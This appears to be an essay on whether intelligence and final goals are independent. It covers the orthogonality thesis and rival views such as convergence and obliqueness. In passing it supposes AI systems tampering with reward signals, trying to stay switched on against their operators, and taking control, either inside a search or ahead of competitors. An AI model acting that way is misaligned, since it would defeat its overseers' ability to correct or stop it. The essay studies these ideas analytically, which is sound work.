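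The 10% figure also depends on how much the people studied differ in ability. They all have human brains, and their abilities differ little compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, who couldn't do the job at all. If ability varied ten times as widely while everything else varied as it does now, the formula for range restriction gives a correlation of about .96 instead of .31. A weak correlation among people is therefore compatible with a very strong one among minds that differ more. But the calculation assumes that the same linear relationship continues far beyond the human range, so it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would succeed at whatever it tried.

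The same distinction is a reason not to judge an AI system's power by its test scores. A model that excels at exams may have no money, no internet access and no way to act unless someone asks it a question. If it gained those things, it could become much more effective without becoming more intelligent. Some human limits wouldn't apply to it, since software doesn't fall ill and its owners can run many copies at once.

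A more intelligent mind's character would still affect what it did with its abilities. The Swedish managers who outscored their chief executives had the ability to do the job and probably the opportunity, but they may not have wanted it. Two AI systems with identical scores could also use their abilities differently if one kept looking for a way around every obstacle and the other stopped to ask.

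## Can great intelligence go with any goal at all?

Psychologists have found almost no link between intelligence and callousness or manipulativeness, so two equally intelligent people may want very different things. But human minds are a small and similar group among all the minds that could exist. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem far apart to us even though their brains were nearly identical. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, as we do, but an AI need not care about any of them. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

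### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at achieving whatever goals one has. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis were intelligence and the other final goals, almost every point would represent a mind that could exist.

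He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have the memory for complicated goals, or the processing power to use them in making decisions. An intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid also might not stay intelligent for long.

The philosopher David Hume held that a belief alone can't move anyone to act, because acting also takes a desire. If he was right, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth there is and remain unmoved. Many philosophers disagree with Hume, but Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could be true even if they are right:

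- A mind might have some other desire strong enough to outweigh any motive its beliefs produced. A smoker can sincerely believe that smoking is bad, feel some pull to stop, and light up anyway.
- A mind might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Someone might build a powerful planner so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

The last of these uses the word "goal" loosely, since a system without desires has goals only in the sense that it reliably steers towards some outcome.

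Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a richer kind of rationality. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, but Bostrom replies that he could still be a superb planner. So even if some goals are irrational, a mind that is intelligent in Bostrom's sense may still have them.

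### Armstrong's existence argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He begins by observing that the morals of famous scientists have varied widely. Darwin was a humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii ran Japan's biological-warfare experiments on prisoners.

One brilliant murderer shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness. But Armstrong's list of scientists can't show that intelligence and morality are unrelated, because he picked people who differed. Someone could make height look irrelevant to basketball by listing a few short stars beside the tall ones. Armstrong offers his examples only as a hint that the two are independent, and the near-zero correlations between test scores and dark traits are better evidence. The scientists also wanted ordinary human things, such as revenge, fame and victory in war,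 so we learn little from the list about whether a mind could want only paperclips.

Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes two kinds of goals: those that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and those so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. Since anyone can make an intelligent agent stupider, he only needs to show that highly intelligent agents could exist with each of the remaining goals.

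His main argument uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that obtains as much as possible of whatever reward it seeks. No computer could run it. But imagine an agent like this with a goal $G$, and suppose it has to design a program for a real machine. It could consider every program $p$ that the machine can run and choose

$p^* = \arg\max_p E[G \mid p]$

which is the program expected to achieve the most of $G$. The designer can't exist, but the program it chooses can. If $G$ is counting sand instead of making paperclips, the same search finds a different program.

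This doesn't quite prove the thesis. The search finds the best program for $G$, but for some goals even the best one might be stupid. Armstrong replies that this would be very odd. If no intelligent program could exist for $G$, a society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to build one would have to fail. It would also have to be unable to pursue $G$ efficiently itself, although people will work at almost anything for enough money.

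Achieving a goal is also different from wanting it. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that test, someone who always ends up making ice cream has making ice cream as a goal, even if they do it only for the wages. So his argument is better evidence of what an intelligent system could reliably bring about than of what it could want for its own sake.

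He has another argument that is harder to answer. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what any action would lead to. A mediocre AI that wanted paperclips could ask it which action would produce the most, and then take that action. Together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. A believer in convergence could reply that the oracle would come to care about people and refuse to help, but that would mean nobody could ever build a superintelligent system that simply reported its predictions, which is a much bolder claim. Chess programs already give any player the best move they can find, whatever the player wants it for.

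### Possible, easy to build, likely

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. The weak form is that, since the task is manageable, some possible mind would do it without pay, just because it wants paperclips. The strong form is that such a mind needn't be twisted or inefficient, so wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of making them. The strong form would be false if a mind could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot that hid how pointless they were, and that blind spot made it worse at planning.

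One argument for the weak form is that there are so many possible minds that surely one of them wants paperclips. If a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are $2^{1,000,000}$ possibilities. But the same reasoning also implies that one of them believes that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts this comparison and concludes that the number of possible minds gives little support to stronger forms of the thesis. The better argument is that false beliefs about arithmetic would make a mind worse at engineering, whereas a mind that wants paperclips has as much reason to get its physics right as a mind with any other goal.

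Neither form implies that people could easily build an AI with the goals they choose, because a mind may have a simple design that nobody knows how to find. Bostrom makes this point in a footnote. He also thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the Arbital article that supporters of the thesis were far too confident. He doubted that a mind could have any goal and still be as efficient as the best minds, and he thought human values were more likely to be an exception than the goal of making paperclips. He has raised the possibility that a powerful AI can keep only goals about its own sensory input, because retraining can check only those. If so, the thesis would be false in a way that makes AI more dangerous.

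It is a further question which goals are likely. In statistics, "orthogonal" usually means uncorrelated, so the name encourages people to think that an AI's intelligence tells us nothing about its goals. Let $P(G \mid I)$ be the probability that an AI of intelligence $I$, among those that people actually build, has the goal $G$. Independence would mean

$P(G \mid I) = P(G)$

for every goal and every level of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply this. If careful engineers built a thousand superintelligences and all of them turned out kind, the thesis would still be true, provided that somebody could have built an unkind one. The thesis therefore can't show on its own that AI will probably be dangerous. For that, one needs evidence about how people build AI and what goals their methods produce.

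### The case for convergence

The convergence claim is strongest when it rests on moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. The argument runs like this:

1. There are moral truths.
2. Better reasoners discover more of them, as they do in mathematics.
3. A mind that fully understands a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. So minds act better as they reason better, and because the truths are the same for everyone, their values become more alike.

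The third premise goes back to Socrates, who argued that nobody knowingly does wrong. The modern philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to reach a similar conclusion by logic alone. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, so they must claim a right to both, and to be consistent they must grant the same right to every other agent. Armstrong mentions an attempt to apply this to AI. The weak point is the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. An AI built to make paperclips needs to stay switched on, but it can try to stay on without thinking that anyone who switches it off has wronged it.

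*The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 essay, argues from moral realism that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. To take over the world, such a mind would have to learn calculus and know that there can't be a married bachelor. If it can discover these abstract truths, the author sees no reason why it should miss the moral ones. Nor does the author think it matters that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maker, since we can equally imagine a brilliant mind that rejects evolution, but would still expect a superintelligence to accept it.

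This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to know a great deal about morality, if there is anything to know. The third premise is harder to defend. Parfit's man has no false beliefs about Tuesdays that better prediction could correct. He knows that the pain will be just as bad and that he will feel it. The essay answers that intelligence includes more than skill at prediction, and that a general reasoner would also grasp which things are worth wanting, which may be true but is the point in dispute.

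One reader of the essay compared all possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each a fully consistent outlook. Reasoning moves a mind towards one of the centres, but nothing shows which centre is true, so where the mind ends up depends on where it started. If that is right, very intelligent minds might each have more consistent values than we do and still disagree completely.

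The author's estimates show how much depends on the third premise. The author gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%. If the thesis could be false only for the reason the essay gives, these estimates imply about a 59% chance (0.50/0.85) that moral truths, if they exist, would guide a sufficiently intelligent mind. By contrast, Arbital reports no known case of someone who is familiar with the advanced arguments and still believes that moral truths must motivate every mind that understands them.

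Armstrong adds that convergence would have to happen even when an AI's makers were trying to prevent it. If convergence were inevitable, a cruel government that built a superintelligence to serve its ends, and checked at every stage that it still did, would have to fail. Designers may well fail to give an AI the goals they intend, but their mistakes could make AIs' goals more varied. He also repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

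### Does education improve people's goals?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more modest case in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which he wrote while working on safety at OpenAI. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks someone would normally have to work to separate its intelligence from its goals. He says that if you accept the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, you can't regard education as a means of moral improvement, and you would want only people who share your values to be educated. He thinks education has in fact improved people's goals, by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He therefore believes at most in what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that intelligence and goals can diverge widely but are still related.

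The name is a joke, but it has an exact reading. If you treat two sets of scores as two arrows, the angle between them is

$\theta = \arccos r$

where $r$ is their correlation. A correlation of zero gives 90 degrees. The correlation of about .2 between intelligence and openness gives 78 degrees, and the .02 between intelligence and honesty–humility gives 89. So a pretty large angle is a fair description of what psychologists have found in people.

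Education is weaker evidence than Aaronson suggests. A commenter on the 2023 essay that quotes his remark wrote that it had never occurred to them that academics believed college made students more ethical, and suggested testing the idea. Schools also teach particular values along with knowledge, and the children they teach already have some sympathy for others. Someone who turned against slavery after reading a former slave's memoir may have cared about suffering all along and only learned how much of it there was. A paperclip maker that read the same memoir would learn the same facts but wouldn't care about the suffering.

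Aaronson also calls the Second World War a civilisation-scale test of the thesis. He says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer people. But Germany had driven out many of the scientists among them because they were Jewish, so they had reason to join the other side whatever their ethics. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union.

### Two senses of intelligence

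Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for instrumental rationality but object to how people use it. In their reconstruction, the standard argument for AI risk has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could end humanity. They say "intelligence" means general intelligence in the first premise and instrumental rationality in the second. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

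They then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people with general intelligence sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. If both are about instrumental rationality, the first becomes doubtful. For example, AlphaZero plays chess and Go better than any human but has no information about the world beyond the board.

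The first half of this reply seems weak, because the fact that some minds revise their goals doesn't show that every general intelligence would. People usually judge one goal by other things they care about, and Müller and Cannon themselves note that we often reflect when our goals conflict. A mind with only one final goal would have no such conflict. If someone suggested that it stop making paperclips, it could consider the suggestion carefully by working out how many paperclips there would be if it stopped.

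The second half depends on how wide a system's skills are. AlphaZero is harmless because its skill is narrow. A system that could reach its goals in business, science and politics would need to understand people, including how they think about ethics. Müller and Cannon therefore question whether such a system could be purely instrumental. But a system could understand ethics without acting ethically, just as a good fraudster understands honesty.

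Still, they are right that Bostrom's definition of intelligence can't settle the matter. It leaves out reflection on goals, so it can't show that a mind which does reflect on its goals could have any goal at all.

*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) has a similar problem. Chang argues that sufficient intelligence doesn't guarantee wisdom, because if it did, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and it isn't. But someone who thinks intelligence does guarantee wisdom will conclude that the thesis is false. Chang also observes that language models still flatter their users even though they are far more capable than three years ago. This is evidence about present systems, but a defender of convergence can reply that they aren't yet intelligent enough.

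### What people expect of a clever machine

Many people seem to find convergence natural, at least when they think about AI. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine experiments with 3,895 participants. In several of them, people in the United Kingdom read about a character with very low intelligence, either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Tom then became superhumanly intelligent by taking a pill, and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. Participants rated the character on scales from 1 to 7 before and after the change.

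In one of these experiments, the description defined intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Myers and Everett also separated moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them. Their estimates imply these average changes:

| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
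| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |

The rise in competence is reasonable, since a better planner should be better at predicting which actions will hurt people. The orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to expect the rise in motivation, which was about twice as large for the AI as for Tom. Participants also trusted the AI more after its intelligence rose, while their trust in Tom hardly changed.

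In another experiment, Myers and Everett asked directly how the breakthrough would change the character. People again expected both the man and the AI to become more morally motivated. They expected the AI to become more trustworthy but also more dangerous.

These may not all be mistakes. An AI with very low intelligence might seem too simple to have any motives, so it would get a low score for wanting to help people, and almost any improvement would raise that score. Participants may also have been thinking of commercial chatbots, which companies train to be polite. Similarly, Myers and Everett argue that more capable systems today tend to match human moral judgements better largely because developers train them to. Someone who credits their intelligence would misjudge a capable system that lacked that training.

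The experiments suggest that the young Yudkowsky wasn't alone in inferring "supermorality" from superintelligence. They are about what people believe, so they aren't evidence for or against convergence itself.

### Which minds could exist, and what happens to one that changes

The convergence claim, in its strict form, contradicts the orthogonality thesis. If every mind above some level of intelligence had to share the same values, very intelligent minds with other values couldn't exist. The inevitability claim doesn't contradict the thesis in this way. Write $I(m)$ for the intelligence of a mind $m$ and $G(m)$ for its final goals. Leaving aside the exceptions, the thesis is

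$\forall i\ \forall g\ \exists m:\ I(m) = i \text{ and } G(m) = g$

which means that for every level of intelligence and every final goal, some possible mind has both. For values, the inevitability claim is

$\forall m:\ I_2(m) > I_1(m) \Rightarrow G_2(m) \neq G_1(m)$

which means that if any mind is more intelligent at a later time than at an earlier one, its final goals have changed.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible, not whether a mind can keep its goal as it becomes more intelligent. The thesis could therefore be true even if greater intelligence inevitably changes a mind's values. For example, a brilliant paperclip maker might be possible even if no dim paperclip maker could become brilliant and still want paperclips.

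Armstrong defends only a claim about which agents can exist, and sets aside whether intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. Arbital accepts that some agents' goals may change as they become more intelligent. Both positions are consistent with the thesis, because Bostrom's wording is also about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

People sometimes defend the orthogonality thesis with an agent that fits the expected-utility formula exactly. Such an agent can become more intelligent and keep the same utility function $U$. If it could exist and remain one mind through the upgrade, greater intelligence would not inevitably change a mind's values. But human beings don't seem to have a separate part like $U$, and according to the obliqueness thesis, beliefs and values don't separate cleanly.

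## Does better reasoning change what a mind wants?

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, proposed the obliqueness thesis in a September 2024 essay of the same name. She expects a mind's values to change as it becomes more intelligent, but she rejects the convergence claim because she doesn't expect all minds to end up with the same values. She also thinks some goals fit a very intelligent mind much less naturally than others, so she rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, according to which wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them.

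If intelligence and goals are pictured as two lines, a right angle between them means they are independent, an angle of zero means intelligence fixes a mind's goals, and an oblique angle is somewhere in between. Taylor guesses that the angle is about 3 degrees, which is very close to zero and far from Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle", though she isn't sure what the number measures. She gives several separate arguments and doesn't claim that any of them is mathematically rigorous.

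### Inconsistent preferences

The expected-utility formula requires an agent to weigh every possible outcome of every action. No real mind can do this in a complicated world, so they all use shortcuts, which can leave them with inconsistent preferences. Taylor argues that more intelligent minds will tend to have more consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones put a mind at a disadvantage.

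The standard illustration is the money pump. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one he prefers. He starts with tea. He pays a penny for juice, another for coffee, and a third for tea. He now has tea again and three pence less.

If he notices this, he can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and his favourite drink will be tea, coffee or juice depending on which he reverses. Consistency is a reason to change a preference but doesn't determine which one, so two men with the same circle could end up with different favourites. Taylor expects values in general to change in this way without converging.

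He could also keep all three preferences and refuse to go back to a drink he has already paid to give up. And a preference between drinks may not be a final goal. If he drinks for the taste, changing his preference only corrects a mistake about which drink tastes best. Researchers can measure whether AI models' preferences become more consistent as the models improve, but even a clear trend would not rule out any consistent set of final goals.

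The argument does weaken the counterexample to the inevitability claim that uses an agent who fits the expected-utility formula exactly. A mind of modest intelligence can't fit the formula exactly, so it can't start out as such an agent. One reply is that a mind can have a goal even if it pursues it badly. A chess beginner wants to win, just as a grandmaster does. But if a limited mind's choices don't all fit one goal, something besides those choices must determine that it has that goal rather than a slightly different one.

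Taylor's model of a limited reasoner is logical induction, an algorithm that estimates the probability of mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a market in which more and more programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, and two versions of the algorithm can assign these different probabilities forever. Yet each version keeps revising its estimates to fit its others, and usually can't identify these statements in advance.

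Taylor suggests that if someone added a symbol for utility to such a system, it would behave the same way. The system's estimates of how good things are would change as it thought, and where they settled would depend on where they began. This assumes that the mind treats "how good is this?" as an open question, like an unproved theorem. A designer might instead try to fix the answer in advance. She notes that MIRI researchers looked for a version of logical induction that starts with fixed assumptions and only updates on evidence, and failed to find one. That makes such a design look difficult, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

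### A goal about paperclips in a world of particles

A mind that learns enough may replace its ontology, the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. Taylor argues that this disturbs any goal stated in terms of the old ontology.

An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible might learn particle physics and begin to describe the world as particles and fields. Paperclips aren't among the basic things in this description, so the AI would need a rule for which arrangements of particles count as paperclips.

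The AI's original goal doesn't fully settle what counts as a paperclip. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram and contains roughly $10^{22}$ atoms. If a clip-shaped speck of 10,000 atoms counts, the same steel will make $10^{18}$ times as many paperclips, but none of them could hold a sheet of paper. If a paperclip has to be able to hold paper, the AI must keep making large ones, and it may also have to decide whether they still count when there is no paper left. AIs that answered these questions differently would use the same factory very differently, and each could claim to be pursuing the original goal.

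De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum description, where atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear at all, it can't plan until it works out what its goal now means.

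De Blanc proposes translating the new ontology back into the old one. Let $U$ be the utility function defined on the old ontology, and let $\phi$ be a function that turns each state $s$ of the new ontology into a state of the old. The agent can then value new states by

$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U(\phi(s))$

If a new state has no exact counterpart, $\phi$ gives a probability for each old state it might correspond to, and the agent takes the average utility.

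To choose $\phi$, he looks for a translation in each direction that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. For example, the agent could translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. The translations are better when this result is closer to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensations.

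De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. The agent can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for translations from random starting points and found several solutions. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle place corresponded about equally to each of the two old middle places. The agent still wanted to stand at the right end, as we would expect.

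This goal is easy to translate because both corridors have a right end. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same translation would give the new second place a utility of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5, so the agent would partly want to stand in a place that didn't exist in its old model. If the extra step to the second place carried a penalty of more than half a unit of utility, the agent would stop in the middle.

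De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He also considers avoiding the problem by making the goal about the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it adopts. He finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent that wants a particular signal may tamper with it.

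Taylor doubts that a satisfactory solution exists. Translation would be easy if a new theory only added detail to the old one, but she says physics hasn't developed that way, so any translation has to distort something. An agent could choose the translation that distorts least, but it would first have to decide how to measure distortion, and she thinks that decision is closer to a preference than a matter of rationality. A commenter on her essay objected that the lack of a solution so far is very weak evidence that none exists.

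The argument gives a good reason to think that learning can force a mind to make new choices about its final goals. It is less clear that these choices change the goals. If the original goal left open whether microscopic paperclips count, an AI that decides they do has made the goal more specific without giving up anything it wanted before.

### What people keep when their beliefs change

People also go through large changes of ontology and seem to keep most of their tastes and attachments. In a 2026 debate about orthogonality, one commenter pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after their first course in quantum mechanics. They learn that matter is nothing like what they had imagined, but their friends and favourite paintings still exist.

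One reason may be that people keep the old description alongside the new one. A physicist can think of a table as a pattern in quantum fields and still put her cup on it. She feels affection for her husband when she sees his face or hears his voice, whatever she thinks matter is made of. An AI could also keep both descriptions, using particle physics to design an alloy and the ordinary concept of a paperclip to count the factory's output.

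Another commenter replied that losing belief in God can certainly change people's goals. The two cases seem to differ because quantum mechanics explains what a painting is made of, while atheism denies that something the believer loved exists. A nun who loses her faith can't go on trying to please God, although she may still want to comfort the sick. A goal also becomes ambiguous when something it treats as one thing turns out to be two. For example, if someone made an exact copy of you and destroyed the original, it would be unclear whether your goal of surviving had been met.

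These are everyday observations, and nobody in the debate offered measurements. Students who take a physics course gain new beliefs but don't become much more intelligent, so their example doesn't show what greater intelligence would do. It still counts against Taylor's explanation, in which intelligence changes values by changing a mind's ontology. If the ontology can change while values stay the same, any change of values in a far more intelligent mind might have some other cause.

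Human tastes may be unusually stable, however, because evolution tied many of them to bodily signals long before anyone had a theory of matter. A goal that an AI learned from a verbal description might have nothing similar to keep it stable.

### Treating like cases alike

Taylor also argues that thinking reveals symmetries. A mind may discover that it treats two things differently although they are alike in every way it considers important, and then feel pressure to treat them alike. She gives several examples of conclusions that sound wrong at first but that, she says, people accept more often after thinking hard about the subject. One is that a perfect copy of you would be just as much you as the original, even though its atoms are different. Another is that people are much too cautious about bets.

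The argument about bets can be made exact. Suppose someone turns down a coin toss that would win them \$110 or lose them \$100, and would do so however rich they were. If they choose by the expected utility $U$ of their wealth $w$, this means that

$U(w+110) - U(w) \le U(w) - U(w-100)$

Suppose also that each extra dollar is worth no more to them than the one before. The left side is then at least 110 times the value of a dollar at wealth $w+110$, and the right side is at most 100 times its value at $w-100$. So each time they gain \$210, an extra dollar must lose at least one-eleventh of its value to them. After they had gained \$21,000, an extra dollar would be worth at most $(10/11)^{100}$, or about 0.00007, of what it was worth at first, and hardly anyone feels that way about money.

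Someone who follows this reasoning may start accepting such bets as a better way to pursue their goals, but they probably want the money for the same things as before. They might instead conclude that they don't choose by the expected utility of their wealth, and could then keep refusing.

Moral examples look more like changes in values. Taylor mentions the philosopher Peter Singer as an example of moral reflection changing what someone valued and did. Singer argues that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in front of you, you should be willing to give up as much to save a child in another country. Someone who accepts this and starts giving to charity may have come to care about distant children, or discovered that they already cared about all children but had been ignoring some. Taylor thinks it is hard to describe every such change as a new belief added to fixed values.

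Symmetry alone doesn't determine which way the revision goes. A person could also restore consistency by deciding that distance matters in itself, or by caring less about the child in front of them. A mind that wants only paperclips and values each one equally has no such inconsistency to remove.

Taylor gives no figures for her claim that people who think more about these questions are more likely to accept the surprising answers. Even if she is right, the reason may be that people who enjoy abstract arguments are both more likely to think about these questions and more willing to accept strange conclusions.

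### Two farmers with different beliefs and values

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Suppose a farmer has to choose between planting rice and wheat. The harvest, in tonnes, depends on the weather.

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 6 | 0 |
| Wheat | 2 | 5 |

The first farmer thinks wet and dry years are equally likely and values every tonne equally. Her expected utility is 3 for rice and 3.5 for wheat, so she plants wheat.

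The second farmer thinks the probability of a wet year is 2/3, but a tonne in a wet year is worth only half as much to him. For rice he gets

$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{6}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 = 2$

and for wheat

$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 5 \approx 2.33$

He also plants wheat. His total for any crop is two-thirds of hers, because he doubles the probability of wet years relative to dry ones and halves the value of whatever happens in them. The two farmers will therefore always make the same choice, even after seeing a weather forecast, provided they both update their probabilities correctly.

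This works only if utility can depend on which world the farmer is in, as well as on what he gets. The second farmer values the same tonne of grain differently in a wet year and a dry one. If he valued every tonne equally, his beliefs would give rice an expected value of 4 and wheat 3, and he would plant rice. He might value grain less in a wet year because its price falls when everyone's harvest is good. But then the outcome he cares about is money, so the table should show money instead of grain.

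Taylor infers that since beliefs change as a mind becomes more intelligent, and beliefs can be exchanged for values, values probably change too. That doesn't follow from the example, because neither farmer's values change. The example shows that an observer who sees only the farmers' choices can't tell which combination of beliefs and values each has. Someone who could look inside their heads, or ask them the chance of rain, might find a clear difference. Taylor herself considers this argument weaker than the one about inconsistent preferences.

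She uses it to reinterpret Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips. He asks us to imagine believing that paperclips bring rewards, because wanting them for their own sake is hard to imagine. But a person who became more intelligent would revise their beliefs about which aliens pay and what counts as a paperclip. If beliefs stand in for values in the story, she says, we should expect a mind that becomes more intelligent to revise its values too. A defender of the strong thesis could answer that the story is only an aid to the imagination, and that a mind which wanted paperclips for their own sake wouldn't depend on any belief about aliens.

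Taylor's remaining arguments are about how minds are built. She doubts that the human brain has a separate store of values that learning and language never touch. People can go from saying they help others for their own benefit to saying they do it for others' sake, while behaving much the same. Some theoretical AI designs do keep beliefs and values separate, but they have a known weakness. While searching a very large number of programs for ones that predict well, the system may find one that has its own goals and takes control. She concludes that any workable separation would look very different from the obvious one. These arguments give reason to expect trouble in building an AI with fixed values, but they don't prove it is impossible.

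### Would competition favour minds that value intelligence?

Taylor doesn't say which values intelligent minds will move towards. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, makes the stronger claim that where minds compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence itself will tend to win. The essay accepts that strange minds are possible and that a superintelligence need not be kind to people, but it argues against the idea that an AI which keeps improving itself will probably go on pursuing something as simple as paperclips.

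One reason is that such a goal is hard to keep. The paperclip maker has to preserve its idea of a paperclip through every change in its understanding of physics, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more useful. According to the essay, a rival that wants intelligence and options for their own sake avoids these difficulties and should eventually outgrow the paperclip maker.

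How much this matters depends on how much effort it takes to preserve a goal, which the essay doesn't estimate. Suppose two AIs could double their resources at the same rate, but the paperclip maker devotes 1% of its effort to preserving its goal. After its rival has doubled 100 times, the paperclip maker has doubled 99 times, so it is half as big. If both had started with a kilogram of machinery, the rival would by then have used more than half the mass of the Sun. If the paperclip maker devoted 20% of its effort instead, the rival would be twice as big after doubling only five times.

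A rival mind that values intelligence might face these problems too. Like "paperclip", "intelligence" isn't a basic term in particle physics, so the rival also has to decide what counts. One commenter observed that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, such as studying different branches of mathematics. A mind that wanted only "more intelligence" would still have to choose between them.

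According to the essay, the strongest objection is that a single AI might take control before competition has had time to take effect. The essay answers that a ruler with no rivals would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for surprises. But a paperclip maker could become intelligent enough for these tasks and still want intelligence only as a means to making paperclips.

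Another commenter pointed to ants, which are very successful without being clever. If small programs could easily copy themselves and one another's techniques, competition might favour huge numbers of simple, fast ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment in ways they couldn't adapt to.

The author says that any of these findings would count against the view:

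- More capable models keep exactly to their training targets even when their picture of the world changes greatly.
- AIs that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited and don't drift towards keeping their options open.
- Agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
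- A single AI fixes a simple goal in place before competition can affect it.

The last of these wouldn't refute the claim about competition, but it would make it much less important. Competition between agents could be simulated, though the result would depend on the environment, because a short game with fixed rules will favour narrow specialists and a long, unpredictable one will favour more general minds. The test about training targets is harder to apply, because someone would have to say exactly what a language model's target is before checking whether the model had kept to it.

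Several critics replied that the essay attacks a view few people hold, because people who worry about AI already believe that goals are hard to preserve through changes of ontology. That difficulty is one of their main reasons for worrying. The critics also pointed out that the strong orthogonality thesis is about which minds a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not which minds competition would produce.

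The critics seem right about what the thesis means, but people may still use it more loosely. In the same discussion, someone described a poll on what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals. Of the 16 respondents, 14 chose the option that there is none or only an extremely weak one. The sample is tiny, and we don't know how the respondents were chosen. In another exchange, someone called Yudkowsky's strong version "pretty obvious", and Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, replied that it was pretty obviously false because knowledge and skills aren't value-neutral. So the strong thesis has defenders, though they can accept it without thinking that an AI would keep a simple goal forever.

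### Values that evolved together with knowledge

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel agrees that values and intelligence are hard to separate, but for a different reason. He starts from the idea that an animal's values stand in for natural selection. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, it eliminates a bad choice without having to be poisoned. Evolution added further layers, so an animal that has learned to avoid pain can see a thorn bush, imagine stepping into it, and go around it.

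On this account, knowledge and values evolved together. Animals notice what matters to their survival and ignore most of the rest, so even their perception depends on what they value. Heylighen argues that any real intelligence needs a filter like this. A chess game has about 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each, which makes $30^{60}$, or about $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities. He concludes that an AI that judged everything by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish working out what to do.

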